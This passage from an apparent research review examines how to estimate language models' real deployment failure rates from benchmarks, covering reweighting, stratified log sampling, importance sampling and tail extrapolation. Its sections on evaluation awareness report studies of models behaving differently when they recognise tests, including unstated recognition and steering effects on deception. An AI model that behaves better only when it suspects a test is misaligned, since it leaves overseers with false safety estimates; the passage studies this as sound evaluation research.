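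This calculation may exaggerate the problem for a real safety benchmark. The detector classified whole exchanges, including GPT-5.2's replies and actions, and might have been less accurate on the prompts alone. The evaluations also included capability tests, such as the AIME mathematics exam, that are unsuitable for estimating how often a model produces harassment. They did not include OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which came from production and probably resemble production traffic much more closely.

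A developer could also not match on the label. Weights need to account only for differences that affect how often the model fails, and a file name may have no effect. Ignoring the label would avoid this loss of precision, but the estimate would be right only if the model failed equally often on test-like and ordinary-looking prompts of the same kind.

### When the same prompt gets a different answer

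Write $r_{\text{test}}(x)$ for the probability that the model fails on prompt $x$ in a test, and $r_{\text{use}}(x)$ for the probability that it fails on the same prompt in real use. With perfect weights and unlimited data, the error in the estimated deployment risk is

$$\sum_x p(x)\, r_{\text{test}}(x) - \sum_x p(x)\, r_{\text{use}}(x) = \sum_x p(x)\left[r_{\text{test}}(x) - r_{\text{use}}(x)\right]$$

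This error doesn't depend on the benchmark's distribution, $q(x)$, so better weights on the prompts can't reduce it. The assumption of covariate shift no longer holds.

A language model responds only to its input, so any difference in its behavior must come from a part of the context that $x$ leaves out, such as the system prompt or an unconvincing result from a simulated tool. Including the whole context in $x$ would formally restore covariate shift. But contexts that occur only in tests have zero probability under the deployment distribution, so the developer would again face the problem of overlap.

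In the invented traffic from the earlier examples, the model fails on 20% of dangerous prompts and the deployment risk is 0.47%. Suppose it recognises the benchmark's dangerous prompts as tests and fails on only 10% of them. Weighting by the true traffic shares then gives a risk estimate of 0.37%.

A biasing function that depends on the prompt and the response together could in principle correct this. Up to a constant factor, it is

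$$\omega(x, y) = \frac{q(x)\, \pi_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)}{p(x)\, \pi_{\text{use}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{test}}$ and $\pi_{\text{use}}$ are the model's response probabilities in the two settings. For dangerous prompts in the example, failures are half as common in the test as in use, and acceptable responses are 1.125 times as common. Counting each failure twice and each acceptable response 0.89 times would restore the 20%. But the developer can calculate the factor of two only by dividing 20% by 10%, and the 20% is what the test was supposed to measure. If the model never failed in the test, $\omega$ would be zero for failures and no weights could recover them.

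The developer might borrow the factor from an earlier model whose production failure rate is known. This works only if the new model reacts to tests the way the old one did, but experiments show that models differ in both the size and direction of their reaction.

### How much awareness changes behaviour

Some experiments support the common worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at Apollo Research and elsewhere, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that removing test-aware reasoning from a model's chain of thought increased covert harmful behaviour, while inserting such reasoning reduced it. The talk also describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that used steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity while it writes. When the experimenters suppressed patterns associated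 with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

Steering is imprecise. If a pattern for suspicious content also helps a model notice that a user is manipulating it, suppressing the pattern could increase misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. The effect can also be limited to some kinds of failure. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering against awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

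Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, found a large effect in the opposite direction. They took 371 role-playing scenarios and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven more natural versions of each. They used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to pick the version that looked most like real use. Six models then answered both the original and the rewritten prompts, and other models judged whether each answer was honest, deceptive or a refusal.

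| Model | Change in deceptive answers after rewriting (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −29.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | −23.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −22.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −2.7 (not significant) |

On average, deception fell by about 25 points, and refusals accounted for roughly half of that drop. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to deceive when a prompt looks like a test. If so, these tests would overstate the risk in deployment.

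The experiment doesn't isolate awareness, however, because some rewrites changed the task. In one original, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumours about a co-worker and must answer a colleague's question in character. In the rewrite, a user who wants the co-worker's promotion asks for advice on spreading rumours. A model might reasonably play a liar in a story but refuse to help a real one. Rewriting also raised the share of prompts that the probe classed as deployment-like only from 14.8% to 26.4%, so nearly three quarters still looked like tests.

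There are other reasons to think that recognising a test can make a model behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, note that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences. That would fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding that models did worse in tests than in production. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases where an early version of the model internally represented the setting as a fake one meant to test whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. In other cases, the model represented the setting as a test, never mentioned this and behaved well. Anthropic drew these cases mostly from transcripts that its monitors had flagged, so they don't show how often either happens.

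The direction of the effect may depend on the kind of test the model infers. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the FORTRESS dataset. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. Part of this gap may come from the prompts, since an obviously harmful request is more likely both to look like a test of boundaries and to be refused.

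According to Donnelly and colleagues, Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted statements of test awareness into the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and the answers changed little if at all. This is good evidence that the statements themselves did not drive those models' answers, but weaker evidence that recognition doesn't matter, because a model may still recognize a test after the statement is removed. Donnelly and colleagues also cite Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who found that training a model on how evaluations are designed may make it score as safer even if it never mentions a test.

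With results this varied, a developer can't apply a standard correction for awareness, such as doubling every failure rate measured in a test.

### Awareness that models don't state

If stated awareness were the only kind that affected behaviour, a developer could at least put bounds on the error. Suppose a model fails in 5% of test samples and states that it is being tested in 1.2% of all samples. At the extremes, awareness caused a failure in all of those 1.2% or prevented one in all of them, so the failure rate without awareness would be between 3.8% and 6.2%. If the model stated awareness in 26.8% of samples, the top of the range that Williams and colleagues found, the failure rate without awareness could be anywhere from zero to 31.8%.

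How often a model says it might be in a test is a poor guide to how often it can recognize one. Donnelly and colleagues describe a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted was 11.0% for Opus 4.5 and only 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A developer who looked only at the unprompted statements would have concluded that awareness had declined.

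Heidari and colleagues found a similar mismatch in six open-weight models. A probe of each model's internal activity distinguished benchmark prompts from WildChat prompts better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty benchmark showed no sign of test awareness. The prompts the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce a statement about testing. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

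Models can also keep behaving differently in tests after statements of awareness are removed from their reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints, which are annotations in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. After they removed all detectable statements of awareness from one model's reasoning, it still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. The size of these gaps reflects that training, so it doesn't indicate how large the effect would be in an ordinary model.

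Reading a model's internal activity is not yet a reliable way to tell whether it has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then used the sign as a label to check ten probes and two other families of methods. None consistently predicted the sign better than chance, even though the model relied on conspicuous cues.

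### Making tests more realistic

Developers can instead try to remove the cues. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish a model's awareness of being tested that comes from the task from awareness that comes from the environment, such as implausible users or tool results. They took coding sessions by the institute's staff and re-created the tasks in a simulated environment. When models saw a real and a simulated session side by side, the best model identified the simulated one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models more easily recognised scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research.

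Some of this task-driven awareness may be unavoidable, because developers want to test models on high-stakes work that nobody yet gives them. Souly and colleagues argue that this awareness need not make a test unrepresentative, since the model would presumably also suspect a test if the same tasks came up in deployment. A test meant to estimate deployment risk therefore needs to produce the same level of awareness in the model as real use does, which isn't necessarily zero.

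Williams and colleagues had similar success with simulated coding work at OpenAI. They let the model that imitated tool results use the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services. With all of these, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without them.

Newer models may be better at telling test prompts from real ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from the UK institute, which again paired real deployment data with synthetic reproductions. Opus 5 told them apart with 95% accuracy, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 72% for Opus 4.7. The institute had improved the instructions it gave to all the models, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier 62%. In the institute's main sabotage test, Opus 5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in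 only 9.8% of cases. It never compromised the research, but the institute says it cannot be confident that the model would behave as well in deployment.

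## Can developers skew a sample on purpose and then correct for it?

Real conversations lack most of the cues that let a model recognise a test, but a random sample of them contains few serious failures. A developer with access to logs can sample riskier conversations more heavily and then weight the results to undo the skew. This is possible because the developer chose the biasing function and therefore knows it exactly. Williams and colleagues suggest this as a future extension of deployment simulation, to measure failures too rare to appear in a uniform sample of a million conversations.

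### Drawing more from flagged traffic

One proposal is to use stratified sampling, with a higher sampling rate for riskier groups. Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of the turns in a developer's logs as risky. The developer randomly samples 50,000 flagged turns and 50,000 unflagged turns, and has the new model answer all of them. The developer finds 50 failures, all on flagged turns.

| Part of traffic | Share of traffic | Turns drawn | Weight | Failures | Contribution to estimate |
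|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.1% | 50,000 | 0.002 | 50 | 1 per million |
| Not flagged | 99.9% | 50,000 | 1.998 | 0 | 0 |

Write $W_h$ for a group's share of traffic, $n_h$ for the number of turns drawn from it and $k_h$ for the number of failures among them. The estimated deployment risk is

$$\hat{R} = \sum_h W_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h} = 0.001 \times \frac{50}{50{,}000} + 0.999 \times \frac{0}{50{,}000} = 10^{-6}$$

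or one failure per million turns. The raw failure rate in the sample is 0.05%, which is 500 times as high. The developer doesn't need Vardi's equations here, because running the filter over the logs has already given it the two shares.

With 50 failures, the relative standard error is $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 14%. A uniform sample would need about 50 million turns to contain as many failures. The developer must still run the filter on about 50 million turns to find 50,000 flagged ones, but running a small classifier on a turn costs far less than generating and grading a new reply.

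The correction is valid even if the filter flags harmless jokes and misses real attacks, because the weights depend only on how heavily the developer sampled each group. Reweighting a benchmark by topic or language assumes that benchmark prompts cause failures as often as user prompts with the same features. This method doesn't need that assumption, because the developer draws turns at random from real traffic within each group.

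### Failures the filter misses

The filter's mistakes do affect precision. The 14% error covers only the flagged traffic, where all the failures were found. If none of 50,000 unflagged turns produces a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate in unflagged traffic is below about 60 per million, which is sixty times the estimate for all traffic. A single failure among those turns would have raised the overall estimate from 1 per million to about 21 per million. To show that unflagged traffic adds less than 1 per million, the developer would have to test about 3 million unflagged turns without finding a failure.

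The share of failures that the filter misses, $m$, limits how much stratification can reduce the required sample. A uniform sample of $n$ turns gives an estimate with a variance of about $R/n$. With stratification, the variance is at least about $mR/n$, even if the developer draws almost all $n$ turns from unflagged traffic. Stratification can therefore reduce the required sample by a factor of at most $1/m$. If the filter misses a tenth of all failures, this factor is at most ten, however few turns the filter flags.

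Suppose the filter in the example does miss a tenth of failures. Splitting the sample evenly between flagged and unflagged traffic would then give the same precision as a uniform sample about five times as large. The best split would put about 91% of the sample into unflagged traffic and match a uniform sample about eight times as large. Unflagged traffic needs most of the sample because, under an even split, a failure there has about a thousand times the weight of a flagged one, so the few failures the filter misses cause most of the uncertainty.

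A developer has to test unflagged traffic to measure $m$. A filter trained on earlier models' failures might catch nearly all of those failures but still miss a new behaviour such as calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues add that this kind of sampling would not be enough if a new model's abilities created risks that old prefixes don't bring out.

### Learning where a model fails

The developer could also improve the filter as results come in. Kim, Gu and colleagues (*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, 2026) did this for mathematics problems, using a population small enough that they could check the estimate. They created about 100,000 versions of each of several school word problems by varying the names, objects and numbers in a template. They defined the target population as a uniform distribution over those versions, so they knew every problem's probability exactly.

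Failures were highly concentrated. On one juggling-ball template, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B came from problems in which two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. Kim and colleagues start with a uniform sample, see which values lead to failures, and draw those values more often in the next round. After several rounds, they estimate the failure rate from the skewed sample by weighting each problem by its original probability divided by its new one.

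For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, this approach needed up to 156 times fewer answers than uniform sampling for the same precision. The reduction was much smaller in other cases. It also depended on the definition of failure. Each model answered a problem several times, and the problem counted as a failure only if the most common answer was wrong. This filters out random slips and leaves the errors that a model makes consistently. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another template, the reduction was 3.7-fold when the model answered each problem four times and 16.4-fold when it answered sixteen times. A chatbot user normally gets one answer, so the reduction for estimating deployment risk could be nearer the lower figure.

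"Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. Most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues report in detail are higher, between about 0.01% and 0.1%, and they left out model-template pairs with too few failures to measure. Within that range, the method could distinguish models that a normal benchmark would score as equal. On one template, GPT-OSS 20B failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen on 0.061%, although both were more than 99.9% accurate.

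Concentrating on known failures has the same danger as relying on a filter. If the learned distribution almost never produces some type of problem, a failure of that type will have an enormous weight on the rare occasion that it appears. Kim and colleagues prevent this by mixing in some of the original distribution. If a share $\lambda$ of the sample comes from the original distribution $p$ and the rest from a learned distribution $g$, the weight is

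$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\lambda\,p(x) + (1-\lambda)\,g(x)} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, no item can have a weight above 10. Half of the flagged-traffic sample comes from unflagged turns, which similarly keeps any weight from exceeding 2.

A developer could apply the same procedure to its logs, since they are also a finite list from which it can sample with any probabilities. Conversations don't come with a short list of settings to vary, so the developer would have to describe them by features such as topic and length. Unhelpful features would waste samples but wouldn't bias the estimate. The procedure would be much less useful for prompts the developer invents, because the developer can't look up how often users send them.

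### Sampling the responses instead of the prompts

Deployment risk is an average over both prompts and responses, and a developer can skew the sampling of either. The weights that correct for skewed sampling of responses can always be computed in principle, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it writes.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, uses this to estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to one fixed query. The researchers draw responses from a proposal model, a version of the original that they have altered so that it misbehaves more often. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the original model's probability of response $y$ and $\pi'(y \mid x)$ for the proposal model's. The failure probability of the query is then

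$$r(x) = \sum_y \pi'(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi'(y \mid x)}\,B(x,y)$$

where $B$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the proposal model is a thousand times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful response, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This is importance sampling, and the estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

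Angell and colleagues showed the need for such a method by sampling the ordinary models repeatedly. They used 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each query once, always choosing the most likely next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it answered each query 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful response. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Some of this increase could come from the grader. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of queries even if the model never responded harmfully. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect grader is a possible source of error.

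Importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with between a twentieth and a tenth as many responses. For example, it could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. It also worked for estimating rates of flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, with about 5% of the usual number of samples.

The evidence is weaker for the very rare failures that make the method attractive. The comparison rates came from 10,000 ordinary responses per query, so the lowest possible rate above zero was 1 in 10,000, based on a single failure. Angell and colleagues left out queries with no failures in the comparison sample. The method estimated failure probabilities below one in a billion for some queries, and 10,000 ordinary responses are too few to check estimates that low.

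It also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. Angell and colleagues tested single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. They explain how to extend the formula to reasoning models and long conversations, though long conversations would also require a model of how the user replies.

### When the weights collapse

Long responses make importance sampling much harder. The weight of a response is a product with one factor for each token, the word or part of a word that a model writes at each step:

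$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi'(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

Suppose the proposal model makes every token of some harmful response 5% less likely than the original model does. After 100 tokens the response's weight is about 170, and after 500 it is more than 100 billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can ruin an estimate when a model can fail in several ways and the proposal model makes only some of those failures more likely.

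In an invented example, a model fails once in a million responses, and half the failures are type A and half type B. The proposal model produces A in 10% of responses but B in only one in 10 million. A sample of 1,000 responses from the proposal model will contain about 100 type A failures, each with a weight of 0.000005, and almost certainly no type B failures. The estimate will then be one failure in 2 million, half the true rate. In about one in 10,000 such samples, a single type B failure will appear with a weight of 5, and the estimate will be about 5,000 times too high. The method is still correct on average, but only because of these rare overestimates, which the developer will probably never see.

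The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size among failures, would not reveal the error. All 100 observed failures have the same weight, so it equals 100, the highest possible value. Yang and colleagues stress that the observed weights cannot show whether a proposal model covers ways of failing that it has not yet produced. A developer who samples flagged traffic has the same problem with failures that the filter misses, but can at least put an upper limit on how common they are by testing unflagged turns.

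Yang and colleagues train a proposal model to make the failure more common while penalising it for drifting too far from the original model. They tested this on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, such as a particular word appearing in a short passage. These events are mostly harmless, but the researchers could calculate their true probabilities directly from the models' word probabilities. For single-word events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for training. With GPT-2 and 128 responses per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is remarkably accurate for so few samples, though a developer might need more precision to decide whether to release a model. The two models studied, GPT-2 and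 the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, are also far smaller than today's leading models.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without using a proposal model. They have the model begin many responses and pause it at intervals to sort the unfinished texts into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy texts in the riskier groups and drop some from the others, keeping each group's total weight the same. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses look risky. The researchers could continue 500 copies of those and 500 of the rest, with the risky copies together still counting for 1% of the total. This is similar to the flagged-traffic design, but it is applied while the model is writing. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average whatever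 rule they use to form the groups.

Their experiments suggest a modest advantage. On one prompt for a very small story-writing model, the best version of the method came within about 1% of the reference rate for toxic stories, while Angell and colleagues' estimate was 35% above it. But the reference rate, 1.24 per 100,000, came from about 13 failures in about a million ordinary samples, so its standard error was about 28%. The spread of the estimates between runs was also larger than their average.

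On StrongREJECT prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, the new method's average estimates differed from the reference by 14% to 26% in the three categories in the main comparison, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. Both methods had an effective sample of only about one to six failures. For the disinformation prompt, where the failure rate was 2.6%, the same budget of 1,024 ordinary samples would have contained about 27 failures, so neither method is worth using for failures that common.

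The new method has a clearer advantage if the developer later widens the definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000, and recalculated the estimates from the existing responses. Angell and colleagues' method gave 12.1, less than half the reference rate, because its proposal model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Versions of the new method that used the model's internal activity to group texts stayed within about 2% of the reference rate.

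A stratified sample of logs is still fairly useful after such a change. If a newly defined failure is unrelated to what the filter flags, the 100,000 turns in the earlier example are only about as informative as 50,000 turns drawn uniformly, but the estimate remains unbiased.

### From tested queries to untested ones

The rewording experiment with Grok-3 shows that a precise failure probability for one query is little help in estimating the next query's. Angell and colleagues used 25 rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT queries, none of them designed to get round the models' safety training. The table gives the results for one query, a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

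| Model | Harm probability, original wording | Harm probability, most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.9 in a million | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 in a million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 200 in a million | 45% |

For Phi-4, rewording a request raised the probability of a harmful response about 200,000-fold. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful responses sooner. To estimate the risk from such requests, developers therefore have to sample many wordings, in proportion to how often people use them.

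Angell and colleagues also tried to predict the worst query in a set they had not used. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

They estimated $F$ from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the results for the other 70% well. But the split was random, so nearly every original query would have had rewordings on both sides. The result supports predictions about more rewordings of the same requests, which is much easier than predicting what users will ask.

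Jones and colleagues extrapolate further, from hundreds of queries to tens of thousands. Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. They found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$\log\left(-\log Q(n)\right) = c - b \log n$$

which means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks $-\log Q$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 typically fails once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a drop of a third. Another drop of a third gives 2.7, so the worst query in 10,000 should fail about once in 460 attempts.

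Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation set, so the forecast can change a lot depending on which queries the set happens to include. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of set sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed were off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a normal distribution.

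In most of these experiments, the researchers measured how likely a model was to write one particular harmful sentence, which takes far less computation than sampling responses. Angell and colleagues note that their estimates could replace this proxy. Neither method removes Jones and colleagues' assumption that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could partly meet this assumption by using queries from a beta test, although usage may change later.

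A developer could combine the two kinds of sampling by drawing prompts from its logs with known probabilities, then using importance sampling to measure the model's failure probability on each. As a related step for future work, Angell and colleagues recommend modeling ordinary users' prompts and estimating failure rates over them. More precise measurements would reveal prompts that fail once in 10,000 attempts, which a developer would almost always miss by sampling a single response to each.

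They would not lower the limit of 6 per 100,000 for unflagged traffic. If 6 in 100,000 unflagged prompts made the model fail every time, a sample of 50,000 would still have a 5% chance of containing none of them, however carefully the developer measured the rest. To claim a lower limit from the same sample, the developer would have to assume, as Jones and colleagues do, that the trend among the worst prompts in the sample extends to the worst prompts outside it.

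## What can be concluded when the bias is only partly known?

Developers often know something about how their prompts differ from traffic without knowing the biasing function. They may have usage statistics, a sample of ungraded conversations, or a rough idea of how hard the prompt writers tried to break the model. A benchmark alone is compatible with almost any deployment risk, so every method using such partial knowledge has to add an assumption.

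| Method | What the developer needs | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Category weights | Each category's share of traffic | Within a category, benchmark prompts and user prompts cause failures equally often |
| Estimated weights | An ungraded sample of traffic | Prompts with the same measured features cause failures equally often |
| Bounds | A limit on how strong the selection was | The limit is right |
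| Combination | A random sample of traffic as well as the chosen prompts | Little, if people grade part of the random sample |

### Weighting by category

The simplest method multiplies the failure rate in each category by that category's share of traffic. Yu and colleagues demonstrate it with refusal rates on AIR-BENCH 2024 for 20 models from 2023 and 2024. They take the traffic shares from WildChat and count every request that a model does not refuse:

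$$\text{expected frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of queries}$$

The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Category | Share of WildChat queries | Claude 3 Opus, not refused | Claude 3 Opus, per 100,000 queries | Llama 3 8B, not refused | Llama 3 8B, per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 2.2% | 1 | 10.0% | 5 |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.14% | 9.0% | 13 | 17.8% | 25 |
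| Sexual content | 5.93% | 31.2% | 1,850 | 19.8% | 1,174 |
| Violence or extremism | 0.79% | 17.2% | 136 | 20.7% | 164 |

Llama refuses sexual and violent requests about equally often, but the expected frequency is seven times as high for sexual content because users ask for it more. Yu and colleagues say that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk, but their figures show gaps of roughly that size between categories, not between systems. If we add up the four categories, the 20 models range only from about 1.2% to 4.9% of queries.

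The claim that the method preserves the ranking of the models is true within a category but not for the total. Claude 3 Opus refuses 84.4% of all AIR-BENCH prompts and Llama 70.9%, but Llama has the lower total in the table because it refuses more of the sexual requests.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample, and they offer the figures as an illustration, not a precise estimate. The levels look too high. For GPT-4o, the method implies that about 3% of all queries are sexual requests that the model answers. In OpenAI's production data for GPT-5.4, only 0.11% of replies broke the policy on sexual content. The models and the definitions of failure differ, but the method also multiplies two mismatched numbers. AIR-BENCH's sexual prompts are requests that a model is supposed to refuse, while the WildChat share probably includes many milder ones.

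Their second example, on copyright, has the same difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo complied with about 0.6% of requests for copyrighted material when testers wrapped them in known jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues multiply this rate by the share of WildChat queries that contain a prominent jailbreak, about 1%. They point out that this share is too high in one respect, because it counts many jailbreaks unrelated to copyright, and too low in another, because people can ask for copyrighted text without a jailbreak.

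Even if the categories match, the prompts within them may not. Write $W_c$ for a category's share of traffic, $f_c$ for its failure rate in the benchmark and $r_c$ for its failure rate in traffic. With correct shares, the error of the weighted estimate is

$$\sum_c W_c\,(f_c - r_c)$$

In the earlier example, hard dangerous prompts fail 60% of the time in the benchmark but 20% in traffic, so this error is 0.4 percentage points and the estimate is 0.87% instead of 0.47%. A much smaller difference in failure rates among ordinary prompts would cause almost as large an error, because they make up 90% of traffic. If they failed 0.5% of the time in the benchmark and 0.1% in traffic, the error would be 0.36 points. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) rules out such errors by assumption. Its deployment-weighted scores allow the mix of test items to change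 but not the distribution of results for items with the same profile.

Vaccination surveys show how badly this assumption can fail. Bradley and colleagues found in a 2021 *Nature* paper that the very large US online surveys described earlier overstated vaccine uptake, even though the survey teams had weighted the answers to match the population. According to Sahoo and colleagues, Bradley's team suspected that political partisanship was one reason, since it correlates with both getting vaccinated and answering surveys. Weighting by age and education treats two people of the same age and education as interchangeable, even if only one of them would answer a survey.

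*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that a weighted survey in India, with a median of 25,000 respondents, overstated vaccine uptake with an average error of 37%. A survey about a tenth of that size had an average error of 14%. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with a benchmark for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points. A random sample of 26 people would have a standard error no larger than that. Seven of the eight earliest German surveys gave figures that were too low, while most later ones were too high, so adjusting for the earlier error would not have corrected the later surveys.

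### Estimating the weights from ungraded traffic

A classifier can be trained to tell benchmark prompts from traffic without anyone grading the traffic prompts, and it can use many more features than a list of categories can. As described earlier, its probabilities can be converted into importance weights, also called density ratios.

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) made early use of this idea for language models in *Prompt Risk Control*. They turn the classifier's output into a range for each weight and take the midpoint $\hat w(x)$. They then keep each graded item with probability $\hat w(x)/b$, where $b$ is at least the largest weight, so that the kept items resemble a random sample of the target. Finally, they calculate an upper limit on the risk and raise it to allow for errors in the weights.

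Discarding items leaves much less data. The procedure would keep about 3,700 of 10,000 prompts in the equal-thirds benchmark, where the largest weight is 2.7, and only 37 of those kept would be dangerous.

In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues used 40,000 toxicity scores for replies to general chatbot queries to bound the median toxicity of replies to 38,961 hostile prompts written by red-teamers. The unweighted bound of 0.00078 failed because the actual median was slightly higher, at 0.00083. The weighted bound was valid, but at 0.01541 it was nearly 19 times the actual median. The experiment also used general queries to estimate toxicity under attack, while an evaluator with a safety benchmark needs to do the reverse. A median also reveals little about rare failures, since it could stay near zero even if one reply in a hundred were extremely toxic.

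Later work gives mixed evidence on how well estimated weights perform. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, trained a score on the verdicts of AI judges to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They evaluated it by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Using 2,816 early comparisons from Chatbot Arena with human votes and 3,590 later ones with AI verdicts, they estimated the AUC for a still later group of users whose votes they had held out.

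Shi and colleagues estimated an AUC of 0.848 after correction, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.814 to 0.881. On the votes, the AUC was 0.810 or 0.812, depending on how they fitted the score. The uncorrected estimate would have been about 0.797, which is closer to those values. Shi and colleagues do not treat the corrected estimate's gap from the votes as an error, because their estimate concerns an idealised score and the votes tested a particular fitted one. Still, this is weak evidence that the correction helps.

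It helped a great deal in their second test, on predicting people's incomes. It raised the estimated AUC from 0.707 to 0.866, close to the true value of 0.855 for the fitted score. But in that test they had created the bias themselves by sampling according to age, which was one of the features available for estimating the weights.

When weights are too uncertain, a method can decline to give a result. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that either certifies that a system will answer at least a certain share of new questions, with at most a certain share of the answers wrong, or refuses to certify it. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified the system in 583 with exact weights but in only 8 with estimated weights. False certifications stayed within the permitted error rate in both cases, while a simpler version without the guarantee significantly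 exceeded that rate in 662 settings.

The method can refuse to certify either because there are too few data or because the targets are out of reach. In the one test on real questions, it refused, and a later analysis pointed to unreachable targets. Liu, Qiao and colleagues also prove that a method given only an upper limit on the weights cannot reliably certify some achievable targets, however much data it has. Their practical method avoids this by assuming that the weight is constant within each cell of a list fixed in advance, which brings back the problem with category weights. When they made selection within a cell depend on how likely an answer was to be wrong, the method issued false certificates and its own checks did not detect the problem.

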